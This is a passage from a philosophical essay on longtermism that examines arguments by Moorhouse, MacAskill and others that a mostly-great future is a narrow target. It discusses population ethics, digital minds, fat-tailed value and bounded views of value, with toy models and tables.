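Most people who have lived since the invention of farming belonged to societies that practised slavery, subjugated women, punished criminals with great cruelty or fixed people's rank at birth. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these practices came from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and that often even the victims did not recognise them as wrong. They think the present is no better in this respect. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

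People who don't care about animals can reach a similar conclusion in other ways. Opponents of abortion can point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and many religious believers think that most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. These views contradict one another, so they cannot all be right about what is wrong with the world, but each implies that the world has lost a significant share of its potential value. None of this implies that the present world is worse than extinction.

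Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, gives two arguments for thinking that our society is unknowingly guilty of serious wrongdoing. The inductive argument is that most other societies have been, so ours probably is too. The other is that our practices could be horribly wrong in many distinct ways, so even if each mistake is unlikely, it may be quite likely that we are making at least one.

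In the second argument, if there are ten possible mistakes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being real, the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. That is a good reason for moral humility, but it doesn't make the target narrow, because a society would still have a 35 per cent chance of avoiding all ten. On a fussy view, the chance of a mostly-great future is something like 1 per cent or less. Getting that low would take 44 such mistakes, or much more probable ones, and each would have to be bad enough to remove half the future's value by itself.

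The inductive argument is also limited, because history contains corrections as well as errors. Slavery, once accepted in much of the world, is now illegal almost everywhere. The record is therefore stronger evidence that any society has moral blind spots than that it will keep them. A mistake can deprive the future of most of its value only if later generations never recognize it or something stops them from correcting it.

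### Mistakes that abundance would not prevent

An easygoing liberal can accept that the present world is deeply flawed and still think that a mostly-great future is close. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this position to that of someone whose life is going well except for severe chronic pain. If doctors find a cure, this person can consistently say that life is bad now, that an ideal life would be much better, and that a nearly ideal life is within reach. Wealth and technology might fix the world's flaws in the same way.

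They probably would cure poverty and preventable disease, and common-sense utopia assumes that war and most animal suffering have gone as well. But some mistakes would remain possible even if everyone had most of what they wanted for themselves. Population size is one example. Philosophers disagree about how to value populations of different sizes:

- On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing.
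- On critical-level views, a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value.
- On variable-value views, value depends on some combination of total and average wellbeing.

Suppose a civilisation can support either a hundred billion people with 100 units of lifetime wellbeing each, or a hundred trillion people with 10 units each. On the total view, the smaller population has only 1 per cent of the value of the larger one. On a critical-level view that sets the level at 20, the smaller population is worth 8 trillion units and the larger one is worth minus 1,000 trillion, which is far worse than extinction. Splitting the resources equally between the two kinds of population would satisfy the total view fairly well, but would still be a disaster on the critical-level view. A medium-sized population might do passably on both views,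 depending on how quickly wellbeing falls as numbers rise, but such a compromise may not exist.

The length of lives raises the same problem. A future might consist mainly of digital beings that exist just long enough to perform one task. However happy they were, this future could have negative value on a critical-level view, because no life would last long enough to reach the required level. A future with a few extraordinarily long-lived people could lose most of its value on the total view, if extra years add less and less value to a life. The inhabitants would have little reason to complain in either case. In the second case, adding people would not make the existing ones better off, so few of them would ask for it.

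A second example is the treatment of digital beings, or minds that run on computers. They may vastly outnumber biological beings, and if they have moral status, society will have to decide what rights to give them. One option is to let humans own them, as we own software today. They might not suffer, but they could be much worse off than necessary. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 beings are digital, that each digital being has 30 per cent of the wellbeing it could have had, and that humans have all the wellbeing they could have. If everyone's wellbeing counts equally, this society achieves about 31 per cent of the value it could have achieved.

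Ownership may also be wrong in itself, even if the digital beings enjoy their lives and want to do their work. If death is intrinsically bad, switching them off or heavily altering them could mean death on an enormous scale. A society could instead give them full rights, including the vote. But since their numbers can grow much faster than ours, they would soon control most of society, and anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might regard almost everything worthwhile as lost. A society could protect their welfare and withhold the vote, but this would not resolve the objections to ownership and inequality. It could also refuse to create digital beings at all. On the total view, that might mean giving up most of the happy lives it could have supported.

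Society could choose badly here even if some people knew the right answer. People who profit from digital labour may find it convenient to believe that it involves no minds, and AI advisers could reinforce this belief if their training was biased. A majority may also outvote the people who are right.

The third example is the theory of wellbeing. Hedonists think wellbeing depends only on how good our experiences are. Objective-list theorists add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and preference theorists say wellbeing consists in getting what we want. Today it rarely matters which theory is right, because money, education and health usually help people on all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest this agreement isn't surprising, because each theory became popular by fitting our intuitions about familiar cases, just as many curves can pass through the same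 few points and then diverge wildly.

A civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might fill the future with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. A hedonist could think this wonderful, while an objective-list theorist could think that it had lost almost everything of value. If the civilisation instead chose lives full of striving, friendship and discovery, the hedonist could object that the same resources would have produced far more bliss in happiness machines. Beings with easily satisfied desires might please a preference theorist but neither of the other two. Dividing the resources equally would achieve only about a third of the value possible on each theory, which is too little for a mostly-great future. Lives that combined all three kinds of good would avoid this problem only if supporting them did not take far more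 resources.

In all three examples, the size of the loss depends on whether value keeps growing as more resources go to the right use. Someone who thinks a third of the resources would be enough for a wonderful future can divide them among rival views and lose little. Some disagreements would still remain, because a critical-level view can count the population the other side prefers as a harm, not just a waste.

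### The rest of the catalogue

Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes. The first generations to settle space may claim essentially all the resources humanity will ever be able to use. If society lets whoever arrives first keep these resources, very few people may end up owning them. If it gives everyone an equal share, much may go to people who waste it or use it to do harm. Some environmentalists, and some people who care above all about preventing suffering, would prefer most of the cosmos to remain a nature reserve forever. This would be an enormous loss to someone who thinks a flourishing planet is better than a barren rock.

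A society might also tolerate some suffering for the sake of autonomy, when suffering matters far more than its members think. It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, as most countries ban most recreational drugs. It might create countless copies of one excellent life and so lose whatever value diversity has, or let some people live short, natural lives while others live immensely long, enhanced ones. Other possible mistakes are more esoteric, such as being wrong about infinite value or about whether we live in a simulation.

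Impatience shows how large such an error could be. In a variant of an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, a choice made in 2100 improves the next year by some amount but makes every year from 2300 onwards worse by half that amount, for a million years. A society that discounts each year by 2 per cent relative to the one before will count the later losses as less than half of the gain, so it will make the choice. Without discounting, the losses are about 500,000 times the gain.

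Trying hard to avoid mistakes isn't safe either. A society that preserved the values of the early twenty-first century would miss whatever it could have learned from further reflection. If it let its values change freely, they might drift towards worthless ones. A society could also become so anxious about moral error that it stifled the openness that moral progress depends on.

The idea that losing one component of value can ruin the whole is older than this catalogue. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a mind that has almost every human value except the dislike of repetition, and so spends the rest of time replaying a single optimised experience. Another such mind wants the feeling of discovery or friendship without the reality, and a third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one component whose loss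 alone would destroy all value, though he does not say this of every component. He argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality, but this leaves open how good a future under human control would be.

Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether the same reasoning applies between humans. Two people's values, like a person's and a machine's, may agree in everyday cases but recommend very different things when pursued to the extreme. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal future would be worthless. But Carlsmith does not claim that human values are this fragile. He says the argument is not airtight, reports Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being slightly different, and thinks many people's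 ideal futures would be far better than a worthless one. His doubts also apply to the catalogue, since a list of striking omissions is weak evidence of how often a small moral difference would remove so much of a future's value.

### Why a great future may seem closer than it is

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that psychology partly explains why common-sense utopia looks nearly ideal even if so many things can go wrong. People often believe their lives would be almost perfect if they got some particular thing, but when they get it, they adjust and see how much more they could want. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill. We may make the same mistake about societies. If we lived in common-sense utopia for a while, our expectations might reset, and we might conclude that the best futures were still a long way off. This could happen again after each improvement.

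This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the treadmill could be distorting the later judgement instead of the earlier one. People sometimes tire of a good life without having discovered that anything was missing from it, and they could tire of a good society in the same way. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that the comparison could wrongly suggest that people will always notice what is missing. A future society could engineer its members' preferences so that they were delighted with mediocre circumstances, and their expectations would then never reset.

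### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill propose that a future's value might be the product of several factors rather than their sum, so a single flaw could remove most of the value of an otherwise excellent future. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because of the 0.03.

In a toy model, a future has *N* factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor gets an independent random score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the future's value is the product of these scores. Each score averages one half, so the expected product is (1/2)ᴺ, which shrinks quickly as factors are added. With five factors it is 1/32, or about 0.03. A five-factor future needs a value of only 0.034 to be in the top quarter, while one at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48.

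We can work out how many of these futures are mostly-great. With five factors, the chance that the product exceeds some number *x* is

1 − *x*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6 + *L*⁴/24), where *L* = −ln *x*.

If the best feasible future is defined as the 99.9th percentile, it is worth 0.48. A mostly-great future must be worth at least half that, 0.24, and about 1.5 per cent of futures qualify. The essay's general definition uses the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64, so the threshold rises to 0.32 and only about 0.6 per cent qualify. The model therefore meets the suggested 1 per cent test for a narrow target at the 99.99th percentile but just misses it at the 99.9th.

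On the stricter benchmark, a single score below 0.32 rules out a mostly-great future, whatever the other four scores are. In this model, about 86 per cent of futures have at least one score that low. Only about 4 per cent of the remaining futures are mostly-great. The rest miss the benchmark because several moderate shortfalls multiply together. Five scores of 0.75, for example, give a product of only 0.24.

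The results depend heavily on the assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and compares each version with its own 99.99th percentile.

| Version of the model | Expected value as a share of the best | Futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|---|
| Product of five independent factors | 5% | 0.6% |
| Product of two independent factors | 25% | 16% |
| Product of five factors, none below 0.5 | 29% | 8% |
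| Product of five perfectly correlated factors | 17% | 13% |
| Average of five independent factors | 55% | 62% |

Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them makes the greatest difference. With the 99.9th percentile as the benchmark, nearly 70 per cent of futures are mostly-great under averaging, compared with 1.5 per cent under multiplication. The case for multiplying is strongest for total utilitarianism, which values a population at its size multiplied by its average wellbeing. It is weaker for a factor like inequality, which we could just as easily treat as a fixed deduction from the value of an otherwise good future.

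Moorhouse and MacAskill use two analogies to support the idea that the factors determining a future's value multiply together. Wealth is distributed roughly as we would expect if many factors multiplied, and people who do well on every factor can be hundreds of times richer than those who do well on most. Someone with good health, work and friendships but severe depression may also have a life closer to the median than to the best. These analogies make the idea easier to accept, but they concern individual people. Whether a whole civilisation's value works the same way is a moral question, so we cannot settle it by looking at how wealth is distributed.

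The factors are also unlikely to be independent. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about population and suffering too. If each future had the same score on every factor, the expected product would rise from 1/32 to 1/6, with the average score on each factor unchanged. Mostly-great futures would also become more common, but they would still make up only 13 per cent of the total.

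The number of factors is partly a matter of description. We could treat digital beings as a single factor, or count their welfare, deaths and ownership separately. With ten independent factors, fewer than 0.1 per cent of futures are mostly-great. The model also assumes that scores are spread evenly, so a society is as likely to score below 0.1 on any factor as above 0.9. Because the scores are random, the model leaves out deliberate efforts to find and correct mistakes, so it can suggest a value for *v* but not for *p*. In the five-factor version, the median future is worth about 1.5 per cent of the best. If an ordinary future were worth that much, settling for one would destroy more than half of expected value whenever *p* was above about 1.5 per cent.

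The model shows how a future can do well on most counts and still lose most of its value, but it cannot establish that real futures are like this. Multiplying the scores assumes the third premise, that one serious wrong can remove most of a future's value. An easygoing liberal who rejects that premise will average the scores or subtract something for each flaw, and the model provides no reason to multiply them instead.

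## Why scale and the best use of resources make the target small

On a linear view, a future's value is the amount of resources it uses multiplied by how much good each unit does. People who hold this view therefore cannot refuse to multiply the factors that make a future good, as easygoing liberals can. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this multiplication makes the target narrow even for a civilisation of free and happy people.

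On linear views, if we divide the future's resources into big enough parcels of space and time, each parcel adds its own value to the total, whatever happens in the others. For example, a flourishing planet adds as much value to a universe that already has a billion of them as to one that has none. Total utilitarianism is the best-known view of this kind.

Let *s* be the share of reachable resources that a civilisation uses, and let *e* be the average value it gets from each unit, as a share of the maximum possible. If the best feasible future uses everything in the best way, the value of any other future is *s* × *e*. A mostly-great future needs a product of at least 0.5, so *s* and *e* must each be at least 0.5, and even 70 per cent on both falls just short. A near-best future needs about 95 per cent on both.

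The benchmark may be lower than this, because the best feasible future is only the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. If that future used only a fifth of the reachable resources, a civilisation that used a tenth of them equally well would count as mostly-great.

### Using nearly everything within reach

Our descendants could affect at most about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill add the condition that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to extremely good use.

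Common-sense utopia does far worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* takes it to be confined to our solar system, and puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10²². Even if the hundred billion inhabitants of common-sense utopia used everything in the solar system perfectly, their world would be worth about 10⁻²² as much as the best one. With *v* that low, a society with a *p* of only 10⁻²⁰ would still lose 99 per cent of its expected value by settling for common-sense utopia.

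On a linear view, the same figure implies that a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that preferring the gamble can seem fanatical, and this apparent fanaticism is one of the main reasons for thinking that value has a ceiling.

But scale alone doesn't show that the target is narrow. That depends on how many of the likely futures are small, and Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think that a surviving civilisation will probably settle other star systems. People might do so out of curiosity, rivalry or a wish for more wealth, without caring whether it made the universe better. If most surviving societies expand for reasons like these, common-sense utopia is an unlikely future as well as a poor one. People who own a galaxy could still use it badly, by leaving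 it empty or by burning through its energy quickly when slower use would have supported far more. Most of the case for a narrow target therefore has to come from how people use their resources.

### Using it for nearly the best thing

If each parcel of resources counts separately, some arrangement of matter and energy must produce the most value per unit, and the ideal future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for epochs, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this hypothetical best arrangement "valorium" in *Beyond Existential Risk*. People who find endless repetition worthless can take the unit to be a whole civilisation with great variety inside it. But if their view is linear, they must still count each further copy of that civilisation at full value.

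The efficiency of a use of resources is the value it produces per unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that efficiency is probably fat-tailed across likely uses, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. Human height is thin-tailed, and the tallest person ever measured was less than twice the average height. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have fat tails. The richest people, for example, have many thousands of times as much wealth as the typical person. These comparisons make the hypothesis reasonable, but most of them concern things that grow by attracting more of themselves, as money and fame do, and it isn't obvious that intrinsic value behaves the same way.

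Moorhouse and MacAskill also point to the astronomical number of things that future beings could do with resources. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if almost all of these would be worthless compared with the best, it doesn't follow that almost anything a civilisation does will be too. Almost all ways of arranging matter fail to produce a working car, but this doesn't mean that General Motors will fail to produce one. We need to compare the best uses with the likely ones, which are a minuscule fraction of the possible ones. Forethought's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* gives a similar example to show that people can hit a narrow target. Few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

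But General Motors is trying to make cars, whereas future people may not be trying to make whatever has the most value. They will presumably use resources for things they want, such as comfort, company, beauty, status or the glory of their god. The size of the target therefore depends on how widely value varies among the things people are likely to want, which we can't infer from the number of worthless arrangements of atoms.

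### Half the best, or a thousandth of it

For a narrow target on a linear view, it is enough that few likely uses reach half the efficiency of the best. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines a much stronger claim, "Extremity of the Best", on which the most efficient use produces far more value per unit than almost all other likely uses. To make this precise, MacAskill and Assadi start from D, the distribution of efficiency over future uses that present evidence best supports, assuming no near-term extinction. They then take two parts of it:

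- D° contains only uses at least 90 per cent as efficient as the most efficient use in D.
- D* contains only uses with positive value, and leaves out any that reach 90 per cent of the efficiency of D's 99.9th percentile.

Extremity of the Best is true if uses in D° are, on average, more than a thousand times as efficient as uses in D*.

The table uses three invented distributions to show how far apart the two claims are. One is a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The other two are lognormal, the shape that tends to result when many independent factors multiply together. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of efficiency is 1 in the moderate lognormal and 2 in the wide one. Physical limits cap efficiency at the point shown, and any use that would have exceeded the cap is given the cap's value.

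| Distribution of efficiency | Best use compared with the median | Uses at least half as efficient as the best | Average of D* as a share of the average of D° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, cap at the 99.9th percentile | 1.5 times | 96% | 73% |
| Moderate lognormal, cap at the 99.9th percentile | 22 times | 0.8% | 7% |
| Wide lognormal, cap at the 99.9th percentile | 480 times | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Wide lognormal, cap at the top one in a million | 13,000 times | 0.0005% | 0.05% |

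All three lognormals make the target narrow. A civilisation that devotes everything to a single use drawn from the moderate lognormal has less than a 1 per cent chance of a mostly-great future. If it instead spreads its resources over many uses drawn independently, the value it achieves will be close to the average, about 7 per cent of the best, and a mostly-great future is even less likely. But only the wide lognormal with the highest cap satisfies Extremity of the Best. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a fat tail is not enough to establish this stronger claim, which depends on exactly how fat the tail is and where it stops.

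The difference affects how much a society loses by settling for an ordinary future. Suppose it uses all the resources it can reach and has a 10 per cent chance of a near-best future, and otherwise gets an ordinary one. If an ordinary future is worth 7 per cent of the best, settling destroys 57 per cent of expected value, which is a catastrophe on the 50 per cent reading but not on the 90 per cent one. If an ordinary future is worth 0.05 per cent of the best, settling destroys more than 99 per cent of expected value.

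The real distribution must be more complicated than any of these. Some uses of resources have negative value because they produce suffering. Both ends also have extra probability, because some future people will probably try to do as much good as possible, and a much smaller number may try to do as much harm as possible.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument is fairly robust, because even someone who is only unsure whether the tail is fat should have a fat-tailed expected distribution. For example, someone might give 90 per cent credence to the bell curve and 10 per cent to the moderate lognormal, with the same median for both. Nearly all the extreme cases then come from the lognormal, and only about 0.5 per cent of uses reach half the efficiency of the combined distribution's 99.9th percentile.

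This is correct, but it doesn't make a narrow target probable. You are still 90 per cent confident that nearly every likely use is more than half as good as the best one available. The combined distribution looks narrow because it compares ordinary uses with peaks that probably don't exist. It may be right to let those peaks guide our choices, since more is at stake if they exist, but that requires a common scale for comparing value across the hypotheses.

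### Evidence from human experience

The most direct evidence concerns pleasure and pain, so it is most relevant if hedonism is true. Both Forethought essays quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. They also quote Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss of his epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. If five seconds of that bliss were worth ten years, each second would be about 60 million times as good as an average second of those years.

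Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating and doubt that either would have made the trade. The source of the second quotation is also unclear. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) attributes a nearly identical passage to Prince Myshkin, a character in *The Idiot*, though he thinks Dostoevsky was probably describing his own experiences. Such testimony is some evidence that rare experiences are much better than common ones, but it would be unwise to base a numerical estimate on it.

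Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, argue that the most intense pleasures and pains people can experience are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. To test this, they ran a survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and received 110 responses. They removed 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't taking it seriously, which left 97 adults aged 21 to 64. Each described their three most pleasurable and three most painful experiences, scored them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the most intense of each kind was than the second most intense. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain, so at least half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next. The researchers analysed these ratios for between 77 and 95 people, depending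 on the question and on how they handled unclear answers.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that about six more steps of the same size would turn a ratio of two into a range of a hundred. The survey covered only one of those further steps, from the second most intense experience to the third, and the gaps lower down could be much smaller. They also ran simulations in which people recalled between 10 and 1,000 experiences, and found that the survey answers fitted a lognormal distribution better than a bell curve. This favours fat tails if the answers are accurate, but there is reason to doubt them. In the sample the researchers used to compare these ratio answers with scores on a ten-point scale, the median scores for the top two pleasures were 9.6 and 8.5, which would make the best only about 1.1 times as intense as the second. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people squeeze extreme experiences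 together at the top of the scale. They may be right, but people could also be using "twice as intense" loosely.

Gómez-Emilsson's earlier report of the same survey shows a more serious problem. The questions didn't specify whether an "experience" meant a minute or a month, or whether it should be physical or emotional. The most common pleasures were falling in love and the birth of a child, and the most common pain was the death of a father. Many respondents may therefore have been comparing how much these events mattered in their lives, whereas efficiency concerns how much value a given stretch of experience contains. The 2023 paper also describes the respondents as highly educated because the survey asked for a "master's qualification", but the earlier report shows that this was Mechanical Turk's badge for workers with a good record. Workers with the badge gave 90 of the 110 responses.

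Despite its faults, the survey bears more directly on the weaker claim than on Extremity of the Best. If someone's best experience was more than twice as intense as their second best, then no other experience they can recall was even half as intense. Extremity of the Best requires the best uses to be over a thousand times better than the average of the rest, and even the hundredfold range that Gómez-Emilsson and Percy defend is well short of that.

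Other evidence suggests thinner tails. According to the Weber–Fechner law in psychophysics, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of a light's intensity adds the same amount of perceived brightness. *Beyond Existential Risk* cites some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern, which would make extreme pleasure hard to reach. But the law might hold only within each kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if holding one baby is many times better than eating ice cream. Gómez-Emilsson instead interprets the law as describing our ability to notice differences in what we feel. Someone in severe pain may notice only large increases in it, although smaller increases still hurt.

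MacAskill and Assadi also report straw polls in which people generally refused a 50–50 gamble between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Fear of death could explain the refusal, so they suggest two choices that avoid it. In each, you can have ten years that are continuously as good as the best experiences of your life. The alternatives are:

- a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years with a net wellbeing of zero;
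- three days of the best possible experience, followed by a net wellbeing of zero for the rest of the ten years.

If wellbeing adds up over time and risk doesn't matter in itself, someone who prefers the guaranteed ten years in the first choice must think the best possible experience is less than 1,000 times as good as their own best. In the second choice the limit is about 1,200 times, because ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. MacAskill and Assadi find the guarantee better, or at least not clearly worse, in both cases.

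This counts against Extremity of the Best, but not decisively. The choices compare the best possible experience with the peaks of a human life, whereas the hypothesis compares the best uses of resources with the average of other likely uses. If the best possible experience were 500 times as good as your peaks, you would be right to take the guarantee, but Extremity of the Best could still be true if most resources went to experiences a tenth as good as those peaks.

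### Beyond human minds

The larger difficulty is that nobody answering these questions has had anything like the best possible experience. Humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that it is much easier to cause a human terrible pain than rapturous joy, and attributes this to evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain anything as valuable that quickly, so natural selection made dangers feel more urgent than opportunities. Minds with a different origin might have joys at least as intense as our worst pains. This makes a high ceiling on pleasure believable, but Extremity of the Best also requires most of the likely uses of resources to fall far below that ceiling. A civilisation that could build such minds might use many of its resources to build reasonably good versions of them.

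The evidence is even thinner under other theories of wellbeing. Suppose we create a being that wants its wonderful life far more strongly than any human wants theirs. A preference theorist would have to decide whether the being gets more satisfaction from that life than we get from a good human one, or whether its stronger desire merely makes it harder to satisfy. An objective-list theorist who counts the appreciation of beauty as a good would have to decide whether some mind could appreciate a thing so deeply that the experience was worth more than a human's appreciation of a thousand sunsets. MacAskill and Assadi see no obvious way to answer these questions.

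They therefore remain agnostic about Extremity of the Best, and Forethought summarises their position as "isn't obviously wrong, but we wouldn't bet on it". That seems right for a claim with such a specific threshold. The weaker claim is easier to believe because it requires only that the best use be more than twice as good as nearly all other likely uses. But it too rests mainly on analogies and on people's reports of their own lives.

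The weaker claim, even if true, makes the target narrow only if value keeps growing with resources. If value has a low enough upper limit, a civilisation can make up for using its resources inefficiently by using more of them.

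## Whether a ceiling on value makes a good future good enough

The most direct reply to the argument from scale is that value has a ceiling. On a bounded view, no future can be worth more than some fixed amount, no matter how many resources a civilisation uses or how well it uses them. If the ceiling is low enough, common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy people, may already be close to it, and another 10²² star systems could add very little.

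Suppose that common-sense utopia contains 5 units of good things, and that *x* units have the value

*f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*/2)

This curve rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches 1. Common-sense utopia has a value of *f*(5) = 0.92. A civilisation that used every reachable star system equally well would have 5 × 10²² units, but its value could not exceed 1. So *v* is 0.92, and common-sense utopia is a near-best future. A society with a 10 per cent chance of filling the universe would lose less than 1 per cent of its expected value by settling for common-sense utopia.

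A ceiling on value fits the common judgement that a guarantee of common-sense utopia is better than a slim chance of something grander. It also limits how much a tiny chance can matter. On a linear view, we can always make a one-in-a-million gamble attractive by enlarging the prize, but with a ceiling the gamble is never worth more than a millionth of the maximum.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most bounded views are still fussy. Whether they are right depends on what the ceiling applies to and how the view combines good things with bad ones.

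### A ceiling on the value of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view caps the value of the whole universe. The universe probably extends far beyond what we can observe and may be infinite, so it very likely contains a vast number of other civilisations.

On a graph of value against the amount of good in the universe, the curve climbs steeply from zero, then flattens just below the ceiling. If we are alone, humanity starts at zero, and common-sense utopia takes us most of the way to the ceiling. If the universe is already full of flourishing civilisations, we start far along the flat part, and everything humanity could ever do would add only a tiny fraction to the total good. Over such a short stretch the curve is almost straight, so each extra star system adds about as much value as the one before. Value is then linear in practice, and the target is narrow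 again.

For example, suppose the value of the universe is *x*/(*x* + 0.5), another curve with a ceiling of 1. If we are alone, common-sense utopia has a value of 0.91. If others have already produced 10³⁰ units, common-sense utopia adds about 10⁻²² as much value as filling every reachable star system would.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a related result for views on which value depends on average welfare. On these views, a trillion people would be no better than a billion equally happy ones if no one else existed. But the average also includes a background population of everyone who exists whatever we do, such as past animals and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas prove that as this population grows, the average view's ranking of our options approaches that of a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average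 welfare. If that average is close to zero, this is nearly the total view.

They illustrate the effect by comparing two benefits: the existence of 10¹⁷ future people with a welfare of 2, and raising the welfare of the present ten billion people from 1 to 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian considers the first benefit about twice as valuable as the second. With a background population of 10²⁰ beings whose welfare averages zero, the first is about 40 million times as valuable.

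We can use their population estimates to work out *v* on the average view. Suppose common-sense utopia lasts a billion years and people live for a century, so that 10¹⁸ people live in it in total. Suppose also that the best future contains 10³² equally happy people, that the background averages zero, and that extinction would leave the average at zero.

| Background population | Size | Value of common-sense utopia as a share of the best |
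|---|---|---|
| Past mammals, weighted by brain cells and lifespan | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 99.998% |
| Past vertebrates, each counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| One large interstellar civilisation | 10³⁵ | 0.000000000001% |

The figure for vertebrates assumes that ten trillion were alive at any time over the past 500 million years and that a tenth of them died each year. The figure for mammals comes from a reply to people who think a mouse should count for less than a human. It covers only the time since the dinosaurs died out and treats every mammal as a mouse, with 1/2,875 as many cortical neurons as a human. Tarsney and Thomas stress that even this background is over a thousand times larger than the present human population. That is enough to make an average utilitarian care greatly about extinction, but too small to make common-sense utopia look poor, because for that the background has to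 outnumber the utopia's inhabitants.

These proofs concern averages, and they do not carry over to a total with a ceiling on it. There, the shape of the curve matters. If others have already produced *B* units and the value of the universe follows *f*, then the value humanity adds with *h* units is

e^(−*B*/2) × (1 − e^(−*h*/2))

The other civilisations reduce the value we can add by the same factor for every option, so common-sense utopia is still 92 per cent as good as the best future, however crowded the universe is. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight only if the curve bends slowly there, and *f* bends equally fast, relative to its slope, at every point. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore need a curve more like *x*/(*x* + 0.5), which straightens out as the total grows.

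Even with that curve, uncertainty about aliens can still support the easygoing view. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that we are alone, and that otherwise the universe holds 10³⁰ units. Humanity can make a large difference only if it is alone, so that case dominates the calculation and *v* is 0.91 again. But someone who reasons this way must plan as though the universe had no other life, despite being almost certain that it is full of life. Their decisions then depend on a tiny chance, which is partly what they adopted a ceiling to avoid.

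### A ceiling on the difference humanity makes

Someone who wants a more reliable easygoing view can apply the ceiling only to what humanity adds to the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On this kind of view, the number of other bubbles doesn't affect how good ours is.

A ceiling on value makes common-sense utopia good enough only if the ceiling is low enough for a single star system to come close to it. Suppose that a civilisation must use 10²⁵ star systems well to get 63 per cent of the way to the ceiling. We can reach only about 10²², so value would stay almost proportional to the number of star systems we used well. Suppose instead that 10²⁰ star systems are enough for the same 63 per cent. A civilisation that filled the reachable universe and wasted 95 per cent of it would still achieve more than 99 per cent of the maximum,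 but common-sense utopia would achieve only about 10⁻²⁰ of the maximum.

A more fundamental objection is that these views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of goodness, and more likely to reach some level. Such an option seems obviously better. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that we can adapt to civilisations. A coin toss decides whether some distant aliens flourish or die out, and humanity must choose between two plans before learning the result. The table shows the total units of good in the universe.

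| | Aliens flourish | Aliens die out |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity goes extinct | 10 | 0 |
| Plan A | 20 | 10 |
| Plan B | 10 | 21 |

Plan A gives the universe an equal chance of 20 or 10 units, and Plan B gives it an equal chance of 21 or 10. Plan B is better for anyone who cares only about how much good there is. But Plan A always adds 10 units to what would exist without us, while Plan B adds either 0 or 21. If we apply *f* to what humanity adds, Plan A has a value of 0.99 and Plan B has an expected value of 0.50. Replacing the 21 with a billion would not help, because Plan B would still have only a 50 per cent chance of adding anything, and the ceiling limits how much value those added units can have.

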